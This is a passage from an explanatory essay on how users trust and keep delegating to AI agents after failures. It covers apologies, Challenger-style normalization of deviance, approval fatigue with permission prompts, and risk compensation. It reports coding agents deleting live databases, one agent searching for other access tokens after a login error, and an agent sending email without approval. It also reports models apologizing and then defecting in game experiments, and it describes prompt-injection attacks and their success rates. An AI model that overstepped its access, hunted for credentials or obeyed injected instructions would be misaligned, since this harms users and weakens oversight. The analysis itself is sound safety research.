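Ashktorab and colleagues drew on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which has twelve features, including an accurate record of what happened, acceptance of responsibility and a commitment to reform. A recorded apology for a long wait on the phone has hardly any of them. Chatbots write better apologies because they can describe the particular mistake and the harm it did.

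In one experiment, participants read exchanges in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, then chose between pairs of apologies. They generally preferred an apology that explained the cause over a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But they favored sympathy when the chatbot had given gender-biased career advice, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The chatbot corrected its mistake in every exchange, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology would bring back someone who had lost something.

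Committing to reform is the hard part of an apology for an agent, because writing the apology doesn't change the model. Within the same session, the apology stays in the text that the model reads, so it might affect what the agent does next. A new session starts with the same model and the same permissions, and the model has no record of the apology unless the software saved one. Even if the software saves a note for later sessions, the agent may not follow it.

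Confessions have the same limits. Crane's agent produced a written one, which he put in the title of his account. An accurate confession can help an engineer trace what went wrong, but it doesn't prevent a repeat by itself. Users also can't assume a confession is accurate, as Lemkin found.

#### Apologizing and then defecting

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave better after they apologize. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers paired each model with a copy of itself and gave both copies a made-up result from a previous round. Each copy decided whether to apologize and gave a reason, then saw the other's message and chose its next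 move.

Across 8,160 games with free apologies, the relation between apologizing and cooperating depended on the model:

- After a round in which it alone had defected, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of the games where it apologized and 41% of those where it didn't.
- GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologized almost every time in that situation, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of games.
- After a round in which both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated in 49% of the games where it apologized and 94% of those where it didn't.

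The models' stated reasons were no more dependable. When Mistral defected alone and gave repairing trust as its reason, 49% of the games ended with both copies defecting again, whereas 74% of such games with Claude ended in mutual cooperation.

An apology is evidence of better behavior only if agents that will behave better are more likely to apologize. Claude's apologies met that condition when it alone had defected. Mistral's apologies after both players defected were evidence against better behavior. GPT-5.5 nearly always cooperated after apologizing, but it apologized so regularly that an apology added almost nothing to a prediction based on knowing the player was GPT-5.5.

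In a second experiment, the models could back an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. After only one copy had defected, mutual cooperation followed apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not those from Claude and Mistral. Apologies with compensation were therefore not a reliable sign of cooperation across models either.

The experiment used games between copies of the same model, with one further move, and a coding agent's accidents may have little in common with a choice to defect. The models also chose when to apologize, so the apology may not have caused the later behavior. Still, the experiment shows that users can't predict an agent's next action from its apology without knowing that agent's record.

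An uninformative apology should not change the value of delegating. In the example from earlier sections, the user gains $35 per task after paying for supervision, and a failure costs $20,000. Suppose that after a failure the user thinks two possibilities are equally likely: someone has fixed the problem and the agent now fails once in 2,000 tasks, or nothing has changed and it fails once in 400. The average failure rate is 1 in 667, so delegating is worth $5 per task. If the agent would apologize in either case, the apology should leave that figure at $5. If the vendor publishes a report that is twice as likely to appear after a real fix as without one, the probability of a fix rises to two-thirds and delegating becomes worth about $11.70 per task.

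### Fixes that the agent cannot override

The user in that example has to guess whether the agent will behave differently, but a fix that blocks the harmful action makes that guess unnecessary. Users were safer once Replit's agent could no longer reach a live database by default, and once Railway delayed deletions ordered by a program, even if the models were still as likely to attempt the same command.

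An agent may promise to respect a user's wishes, but the user can't tell from that reply whether software enforces the limit or whether it depends on the model following an instruction. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of 12 open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. In one assistant, Sentient, the program itself holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another, GAIA, instructs the model not to repeat offers that the user has declined, and that limit holds only if the model complies.

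Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. After one woman's agent changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she made its access read-only. The researchers found that users tended to add enforced limits like this one only after something had gone wrong.

Even a firm limit on an agent prevents only some failures. An agent with read-only access can't delete a file, but it may still be able to send the contents to the wrong person. The limit therefore justifies more confidence only about the failures it prevents.

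People may give safeguards too little credit. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some groups the adviser missed an invalid course choice, and then either the adviser or an AI tool caught it. Everyone received a valid schedule, but the mistake still reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to consult them again. The AI tool gained no significant trust from catching it. If people react to agents the same way, a backup that saves their data may do little to change how they feel, even though it greatly reduces the loss.

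### Delegation regret

Users can regret that an agent acted without their authorization even when they accept that it did a competent job. *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret.

In one study, 20 computer science students were asked to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students used a test email account and made-up documents. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures.

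| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file, so the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't cause this concern, and that it probably depends on whether the action is irreversible or visible to other people. The two tasks differed in too many ways to say whether irreversibility or visibility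 mattered more.

It is not entirely clear that the students had authorized the email. The task was to write and send it, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to do so but thought it should still have waited for a person to review the message. People may give an instruction and still expect a final chance to stop the agent before it acts. The email also had the lowest score for success, so the agent's weaker performance may explain some of the fall in trust.

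In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, poor work damages a user's belief in an agent's ability, while acting without permission damages belief in its integrity. Improving the agent's writing would not restore the trust of a student who wanted to read the email before the agent sent it. That student needs a preview and an approval step, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews.

Despite the regret, no student ruled out using OpenClaw, though eighteen thought it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Nine would have kept it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would have used it for many everyday tasks. But they hadn't suffered a real loss, so their answers are weak evidence of what someone would do after an unwanted email reached a client.

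### Delegating without trust

Trust repair can explain continued delegation only if the user's delegation depended on trust, and for some people it never did. One chatbot user told Beacock and colleagues in an interview that he had no trust to break.

The more a failure would cost, the more confident a user needs to be before delegating. In the running example, the break-even failure probability is $35 divided by the loss. With a loss of $20,000, delegating pays only if the user is more than 99.8% sure that the task won't end in a costly failure. If a backup cuts the loss to $2,000 at no extra cost, the user needs to be about 98% sure. If the agent works in a disposable copy where a failure wastes $100 worth of time, 65% is enough, so a user who expects one task in three to fail would still gain slightly on average.

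Such a user still trusts that the copy is separate from the live system, or that the backup will restore. Crane held a similar belief about his token, and it was wrong. After a failure, checking the safeguards may matter more than deciding how to feel about the agent.

Planning for failure also works better when the failures follow a pattern. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 106 papers, concludes that users can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. If an agent always mishandles time zones, its user can check the times, but if it occasionally does something destructive for no apparent reason, the user has to limit everything it can access.

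Trust and reliance can also change by very different amounts. In the brick experiment, average trust was 65.2 at the end of the fetching task and 61.0 at the end of the counting task, but willingness to delegate again fell by 27 percentage points between the first failure and the second. Many students may already have been close to giving up, so a small loss of trust was enough to make them refuse. They may also have been counting failures, since those who refused commonly mentioned two errors in two simple tasks.

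Others leave because supervision becomes too much work, which an apology wouldn't reduce. One woman in Feng and colleagues' interviews had an agent that kept choosing the wrong tools. She tried changing its instructions and giving it fewer tools, but the errors kept returning until she "no longer had that patience." She moved much of her use from Claude to GPT. Another woman, who also had less time for her system, put it aside for a while after repeated repairs failed to restore the personality she knew.

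Some users, though, are mainly trying to repair trust. Nine of the ten women described their agents as romantic partners. One felt hurt when hers failed to remember her, even though she knew the cause was technical. She told the agent she was hurt before they discussed how to change the system, and she generally felt that trust and closeness could return. A firm whose agent updates customer records has much less reason to want this kind of reconciliation.

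### Calibrated trust

Experiments on trust repair usually treat a return to the earlier level of trust as success. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See proposed a better standard, calibration, which means that trust matches what the system can actually do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to neglect one that would help. By this standard, a successful repair may leave the user trusting the agent less than before the failure.

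Suppose each task an agent does is worth $35 to its user before counting failures, and the agent has a $20,000 failure once in 500 tasks. The user initially believes the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. After a failure, they revise their estimate to 1 in 600, which is nearly right, but a moving apology persuades them to return to 1 in 10,000. They now think they gain an average of $33 per task, when they actually lose $5. In an experiment that measured only regained trust, the apology would look like a complete success.

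Someone who gave up on an agent after an early, unlucky failure trusts it too little, and good evidence about other people's results would rightly persuade them to use it again.

The students who worked with the robot may have been fairly well calibrated. For many of the questions, they estimated what percentage of the time the robot would behave in a certain way. By the end of both tasks it had succeeded twice and failed twice, so an average score of 61 was not too low. It was also reasonable for the apology to raise their ratings of its friendliness more than those of its competence, because they had seen it apologize but had not seen it succeed since the failure.

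Lee and See also asked whether people trust each function of a system to a different degree or trust the system as a whole. The students who used OpenClaw trusted it less to send an email than to compare internships. A user whose agent has deleted a database may be right to keep letting it write code while refusing it access to live data. Vendors can help by reporting how often a failure occurs, what caused it, and how the same loss could still happen after the fix. Such a report could lower users' trust and still leave them better off, as Crane would have been if he had trusted his access token less.

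## Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. Through this process, a team can accept more and more risk from an agent without trusting it any more than before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

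### The O-ring record

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the rings, which made any damage a departure from the design. Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol went through much the same steps each time damage appeared:

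1. Engineers found a signal of danger, such as a ring that hot gas had partly eroded.
2. They reported it as a problem and studied it.
3. A formal review concluded that the risk was acceptable.
4. The shuttle flew again, and that amount of damage became the new baseline.
5. When more damage appeared, engineers compared it with the new baseline instead of the original design.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. After more erosion on a flight in February 1984, engineers calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring cut to imitate 0.095 inches of erosion still held at about three times the booster's normal pressure. The reviewers decided that erosion was no reason to stop flying.

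In January 1985, after exceptionally cold weather in Florida, gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol concluded that cold made this more likely but the risk was acceptable. On a flight that April, gas burned through the first ring in another type of joint and began to erode the backup ring. A NASA manager imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

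The evening before that flight, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

The flight records contained stronger evidence than the engineers presented. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found joint damage on all four flights with rings at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 304. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, which hid the difference between cold and warm flights.

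### Following the rules

Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules as they understood them, rather than breaking them to keep to a schedule. Engineers reported the damage, managers held the required reviews, and both wrote down their reasons for flying. "Acceptable risk" was an official NASA category with its own paperwork. The managers' demand for hard numbers on the evening before the launch was also normal practice, and by that standard the engineers' worry about the cold looked like intuition.

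Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against the launch, told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening they had to show that it was unsafe. If he was right, rule-following explains the years of accepted erosion better than it explains the final decision.

Vaughan's account implies that a firm can hold every required review and still end up far from its original standard if reviewers check only whether the latest problem is much worse than the last one. People who join later may never learn that the standard used to be stricter.

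*Disaster Incubation* compares normalization of deviance with Scott Snook's idea of drift, in which separate groups repeat practices that work well locally until those practices conflict with wider standards. Drift may fit the PocketOS case better. Crane kept a token in a file, Railway gave such tokens full authority, and Cursor's agent could run commands with any credentials it found. Each arrangement was convenient for the people who made it, and there is no sign that any of them had reviewed a danger and accepted it.

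### Lucky escapes

An eroded O-ring that still seals is a near miss, an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from such events. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes a version in which the manager skipped a review of an unmanned spacecraft and did not investigate a possible design problem. In the near-miss condition, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because of where the sun happened to be.

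Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed, even though the manager made the same decisions in all three cases.

Other experiments in the series tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive. A severe storm was almost certain, and it would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Screenshots in Dillon and Tinsley's *Electronic Companion* (2008) show that only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. According to the 2011 article, about three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

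Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants took a larger risk after earlier safe drives because the same probability of failure worried them less. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of that probability. If they had, driving might have been sensible, because earlier safe drives are some evidence that storms are less dangerous than the forecast suggests.

How a user counts near misses can meaningfully change their estimate of an agent's risk. Suppose a user expects the agent to attempt a forbidden deletion once in 1,000 tasks. Half the folders it can reach have no backup, so half the attempts would cause a $20,000 loss, which works out to one loss per 2,000 tasks. The user gives their initial estimate as much weight as evidence from 2,000 tasks. In the next 500 tasks, the agent makes one forbidden deletion, in a folder that happens to have a backup.

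Two users who see the same event can revise their estimates in opposite directions. A user who records 500 successes lowers the estimated loss rate to 1 in 2,500 tasks, and the expected loss falls from $10 to $8 per task. A user who records the attempt now has three attempts in 2,500 tasks. On average, half of these would be harmful, so the estimated loss rate is about 1 in 1,667 tasks and the expected loss rises to $12 per task.

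#### When near misses make people careful

A near miss can encourage either risk or caution, depending on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes disasters that people think they avoided from disasters that they think almost happened. Dillon calls these resilient and vulnerable near misses in *Close encounters*. People tend to find the next storm less threatening if the last one turned away and left no trace, but they tend to prepare if it left a tree lying beside the house.

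*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss. A near miss with obvious negative details didn't have this effect. The harmless near miss made participants more optimistic but didn't change their general appetite for risk.

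These experiments mostly describe hypothetical situations, and the effect doesn't always appear when money is at stake. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 paid participants traded insurance against a spin of a roulette wheel. One of the 18 fields cost an uninsured player 18 units of experimental money, and landing on either field beside it counted as a near loss. When participants valued the insurance individually, near losses made no significant difference. When they traded with one another, buyers became more cautious after a near loss, offering about 0.26 units more.

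The players could see the exact odds, and near losses didn't change them, so a sensible player had no reason to react. An agent's user rarely knows the odds and has to infer them from events. Each player also saw only about two near losses, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data from 1978 in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, in which unnecessary evacuations for the first had only a minor influence on decisions about the second.

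Normalization may help explain why people keep delegating after a costly failure if that failure was also a near miss. This was the case for both Lemkin and Crane, who recovered their data. Crane was lucky that Railway had a copy he didn't know about. If he came to remember the episode as a sign that the system could withstand a failure, these experiments suggest that he would take more risk. But his demand for narrower tokens suggests that he saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

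### Learning, complacency and cost-cutting

A group can stop following a safety rule for reasons other than normalization. Suppose a team starts with the rule that a person must approve every deletion by its agent.

| What happens to the rule | Why | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The team drops it for test databases | Trials show that the agent can't reach live data from there | Justified learning |
| The rule stays, but people approve deletions without reading them | Other work takes their attention | Automation complacency |
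| The team drops it, expecting some bad deletions | Approvals take up too much paid time | Cost-cutting |
| The team drops it after several unrequested deletions | None of them destroyed anything important | Normalization of deviance |

Safety rules can be too strict. New users often guess at theirs, and someone who never relaxed any of them would lose much of the benefit of using agents.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by the person who is supposed to supervise it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It differs from normalization of deviance in that a complacent supervisor may still believe in the original standard and would be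 alarmed to learn what they had missed, while a team that has normalized the same failures already knows about them and isn't alarmed.

Cost-cutters knowingly accept more danger to save money or time. Vaughan rejected the idea that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives, although she thought schedules and budgets had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. In practice, cost-cutting and normalization overlap, because a team that wants to save time will find it easier to believe that last month's odd deletion was harmless.

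#### A test for relaxed rules

Knowing whether the group relaxed its standard because of evidence about the hazard or only because no disaster followed helps to separate justified learning from normalization.

A long run without disaster is some evidence about the hazard, so the test also depends on whether the run was long enough. By the rule of three, 24 successful shuttle flights could not rule out a failure rate of one in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a figure the flight record was far too short to support.

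NASA's case also shows that a group can have real evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. The laboratory test on the cut ring provided evidence about erosion, but it didn't show how well a cold, stiff ring would seal or why gas was reaching the rings. Good evidence about an agent has to come from the conditions in which it will work and cover the way it might fail.

Replit's separation of development and live databases reduced the hazard, so users had a reason to let the agent work more freely on development data.

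SaaStr's advice to review every output for the first 30 days is harder to judge. An agent that does ten tasks a day would finish 300 in that time, and even if all of them went well, its failure rate could still be 1 in 100. But someone who reads every output will notice harmless mistakes, which occur more often than disasters and show how the agent tends to go wrong. If SaaStr uses those mistakes to decide when to stop reviewing, it is learning about the hazard rather than just waiting for 30 days to pass.

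The brunch email matches several of Vaughan's steps, because SaaStr's team considered a breach of a written rule and decided to tolerate it. One tolerated email isn't a pattern, but it would become one if the agent broke the rule again and the team judged the second email by the first instead of by the rule.

### Rehberger and prompt injection

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is particularly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

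His argument starts from the fact that a language model's output is unreliable. The model won't always follow its instructions, and an attacker can make it even less reliable. Yet vendors increasingly let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Because most of these actions turn out well, vendors and their customers mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security, and they relax their guard or remove human oversight altogether.

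Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had been worrying about the same problem. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm. Such an attack may be the most effective way to get people to take the risk seriously, even though everyone wants to avoid one.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents. The rule of three assumes each task carries the same risk, but attackers choose when to act. They may ignore a small firm's agent for a year and then target it when it gains access to payments. An agent could complete 10,000 tasks safely because nobody had tried to attack it.

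Rehberger's argument is less convincing as a description of what every vendor knows, because some vendors test for prompt injection without waiting for a real attack. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing firm. When the agents ran without permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

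Those results are evidence about the hazard, so a firm that relaxed a rule because of them would be relying on more than luck. But the evidence is limited, because Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could optimize them against the current one. The gap between the models also shows that a firm could multiply its exposure by switching models, even if its rules stayed the same.

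Rehberger's essay describes a general tendency and doesn't establish how many firms started with a stricter standard. A company that gave its first agent full access on the first day was careless, but this wasn't normalization of deviance because the company had never followed a stricter standard.

### Approving almost everything

Permission prompts are the most familiar safety measure for coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts and describes "approval fatigue," in which people gradually pay less attention to what they are approving. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting a figure of 97%.

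A high approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, because most commands are safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless commands that would waste time. A careless user rejects 30 time-wasting commands and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. The rise from 93% doesn't show carelessness either, since a better model would propose fewer commands worth rejecting.

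Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything they are shown. Plans may get more attention because there are fewer of them. They are also easier to disagree with, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

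The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than Crane would be with his customers' bookings. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands that were meant to look dangerous.

In the running example, an unsupervised agent's failures cost an average of $40 a task. If approving its actions costs $5 a task and prevents 13.6% of those losses, it saves $5.44 and barely pays for itself. If it prevents only 5%, it saves $2 and isn't worth doing. A user who learned this would have a good reason to drop the approval prompts, because they would be a weak safeguard. But the agent would be as dangerous as before, so the user would need a better safeguard to replace them.

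The decline during a session looks more like complacency than normalization. The testers probably stopped reading the prompts; they didn't adopt a new standard between the first and the fiftieth.

Lasting changes to the settings are closer to what Vaughan described. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In Anthropic's earlier data, experienced users had chosen that setting more often.

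These figures show that users relaxed a default, but not why. Some may have been working in a disposable copy where nothing valuable could break, and that would pass the test. Others may just have wanted fewer interruptions. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic set the default, and many users may never have adopted it as their own standard.

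### The Amazon outages

In March 2026 Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagreed publicly about whether AI had contributed to a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents had hit Amazon's retail website in a week. During one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March.

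A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the *Financial Times*, which had seen both versions of the note, wrote that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

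Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error and said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and noted that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its claims.

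Both accounts could be largely accurate, because Amazon's reply concerned outages in a single week, while the original note reportedly described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. An editor might have deleted the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the two versions of the note don't show which.

Amazon considered the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI" because a person had acted on the agent's advice. One could just as reasonably call it an agent's error that a person failed to catch. If a firm records every such case as user error, the agent will look safe in its records however often it gives bad advice, and a later review will start from a misleading baseline.

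The known facts don't show that Amazon had normalized deviance. If safeguards for the new uses were not yet in place, engineers may have had no standard to depart from. Amazon also planned to tighten its process after the run of incidents, which is the opposite of accepting them. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the site's most critical parts, according to CNBC reporting that Roytburg cites.

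### Evidence before a disaster

People usually speak of normalization of deviance after a disaster, when every relaxed rule looks like an ignored warning. That makes the concept suspiciously easy to apply. NASA accepted many anomalies on the shuttle, and most never hurt anyone. Falling foam had hit shuttles for years before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Investigators could see the pattern afterwards, but anyone listing NASA's accepted anomalies in 2002 would have had no simple way to tell which one would be fatal.

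Normalization of deviance doesn't have to end in disaster, so people can look for it before one happens. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how flagrant departures from standards of medical practice can persist for years. On any ordinary day, an observer could compare what hospital staff do with the written standard.

A firm that uses agents could keep a record for the same purpose. Before the agent starts work, the firm would write down its standard and the result that would make it tighten the rules. Whenever somebody relaxed a rule, they would record the date, their reason and the number of tasks they based the decision on. The firm would also log near misses as failures that chance prevented. Anthropic keeps such a log internally. It includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database and another that searched for other access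 tokens after a login error. The second case closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

Suppose a team decides to suspend its agent if it attempts more than one unrequested deletion in 1,000 tasks. It records three in the first 1,000, all harmless, and raises the limit to five. It then records six and raises the limit to ten, again because nothing important was lost. Anyone reading that record could recognize normalization of deviance before the first serious loss. The same increases would reflect justified learning if the team had made them because it had moved the agent to a copy of the system with tested backups.

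With enough such records, researchers could test whether normalization predicts losses. They might compare two similar groups of 100 teams, one that relaxed its rules only because nothing had gone wrong and one that tested the hazard before relaxing them. If each team delegated 1,000 tasks and the group that tested had one costly failure per 2,000 tasks, that group would have about 50 failures. If relying on luck doubled the rate, the other group would have about 100, a difference large enough to detect. The researchers would have to classify the teams before counting failures, so that knowing which teams had failed couldn't influence which ones they called deviant.

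## Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has reduced the expected harm. A team that relaxes its rules because it has tested backups is responding to evidence rather than luck, but it can still lose as much as before. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from the 1930s that better brakes would not make driving safer by themselves, because drivers would get used to stopping sooner and keep the same relative margin.

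### How much of the benefit people give back

Suppose a safeguard would cut weekly losses from $100 to $20 if nobody changed their behavior, but people take more risk and losses fall only to $80. The extra risk offsets $60 of the expected $80 saving, or 75%. The most modest claim about risk compensation is that this offset is above zero. If so, the safeguard does less good than its designers expected, but it still reduces harm as long as the offset is below 100%.

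In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that US drivers had offset virtually all the benefit of new car safety rules. His estimate covered only one set of rules, and people could respond differently to others.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a general law he called risk homeostasis. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the theory holds that people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by behaving safely or unsafely. They adjust their behavior until the actual risk matches the target, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. If Wilde is right, safeguards that don't change the target won't reduce total harm in the long run.

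### The price of risk

People can compensate for a safeguard without making any mistake. In the running example, a user gains $35 from each task after paying for supervision, and failures cost an average of $10 a task. Suppose the failures are all deletions and the user runs ten unattended tasks a week. The user doesn't delegate a long list of minor tasks that would bring in only $6 each, because each would lose $4 on average.

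A backup then cuts the cost of a deletion by 80%, so the expected loss falls to $2 a task. Each minor task is now worth $4, and the user adds 30 of them. With four times as many tasks, weekly deletion losses fall only 20%, from 10 × $10 = $100 to 40 × $2 = $80. At 50 tasks a week, they would be back to $100. In general, if a safeguard cuts the loss per task by a share s, running 1/(1 − s) times as many tasks cancels the saving.

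Backups can't undo a message the agent has sent or a leak of data. If those failures cost another $1 a task on average, their total cost quadruples along with the number of tasks.

| Arrangement | Unattended tasks a week | Deletion losses | Losses that backups don't cover | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 10 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Backup, same number of tasks | 10 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
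| Backup, four times as many tasks | 40 | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Backup, five times as many tasks | 50 | $100 | $50 | $150 |

With 40 tasks, total losses are higher than they were without the backup. But the user is still $170 a week better off, because the old tasks have become cheaper and the new ones bring in more than they cost. So a rise in losses after a safeguard is added doesn't show that anyone has been careless.

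#### Less checking instead of more tasks

People can also compensate by taking less care over each task. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes activity levels from care levels. For a driver, these are the distance driven and the caution taken on each mile. For someone using an AI agent, care mostly means supervising it.

In the earlier supervision example, each failure cost $20,000, and every $5 of checking prevented three-quarters of the remaining failures. The best choice was to spend $10 a task, which left one failure in 8,000 tasks. If a backup reduces the loss from each failure to $4,000, the second $5 of checking costs more than it saves, so the user should spend only $5 a task and accept one failure in 2,000 tasks.

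Failures are then four times as common and each costs a fifth as much, so deletion losses again fall by 20%, from $2.50 to $2 a task. The user saves $5.50 a task, and $5 of that is time they no longer spend checking. If the checks they dropped also caught three-quarters of the leaks, leaks become four times as common too.

Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The user in these examples bears the loss from every deletion, and the backup makes that loss smaller.

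### Evidence from the road

Engineering studies in the early 1970s implied that US road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices that the law had begun to require in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the federal rules, and used it to project what later rates would have been without them. Actual death rates were about as high as projected. His yearly data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more outside them, as one would expect if better-protected drivers were driving more dangerously. Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

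Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found that seat belts and the new car designs greatly reduced occupant deaths. This doesn't quite refute Peltzman, because belts can make each crash less deadly while the number of crashes goes up. The more serious problem is that Peltzman based his projection on 19 years of national figures, so anything else that changed on American roads after 1965 would look like an effect of the rules.

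Later estimates of the offset were smaller. Crandall and Graham (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no sign of an offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found offsetting behavior but had used aggregate data, which can't show whether the people driving more dangerously were the ones with the safer cars.

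#### Seat belts

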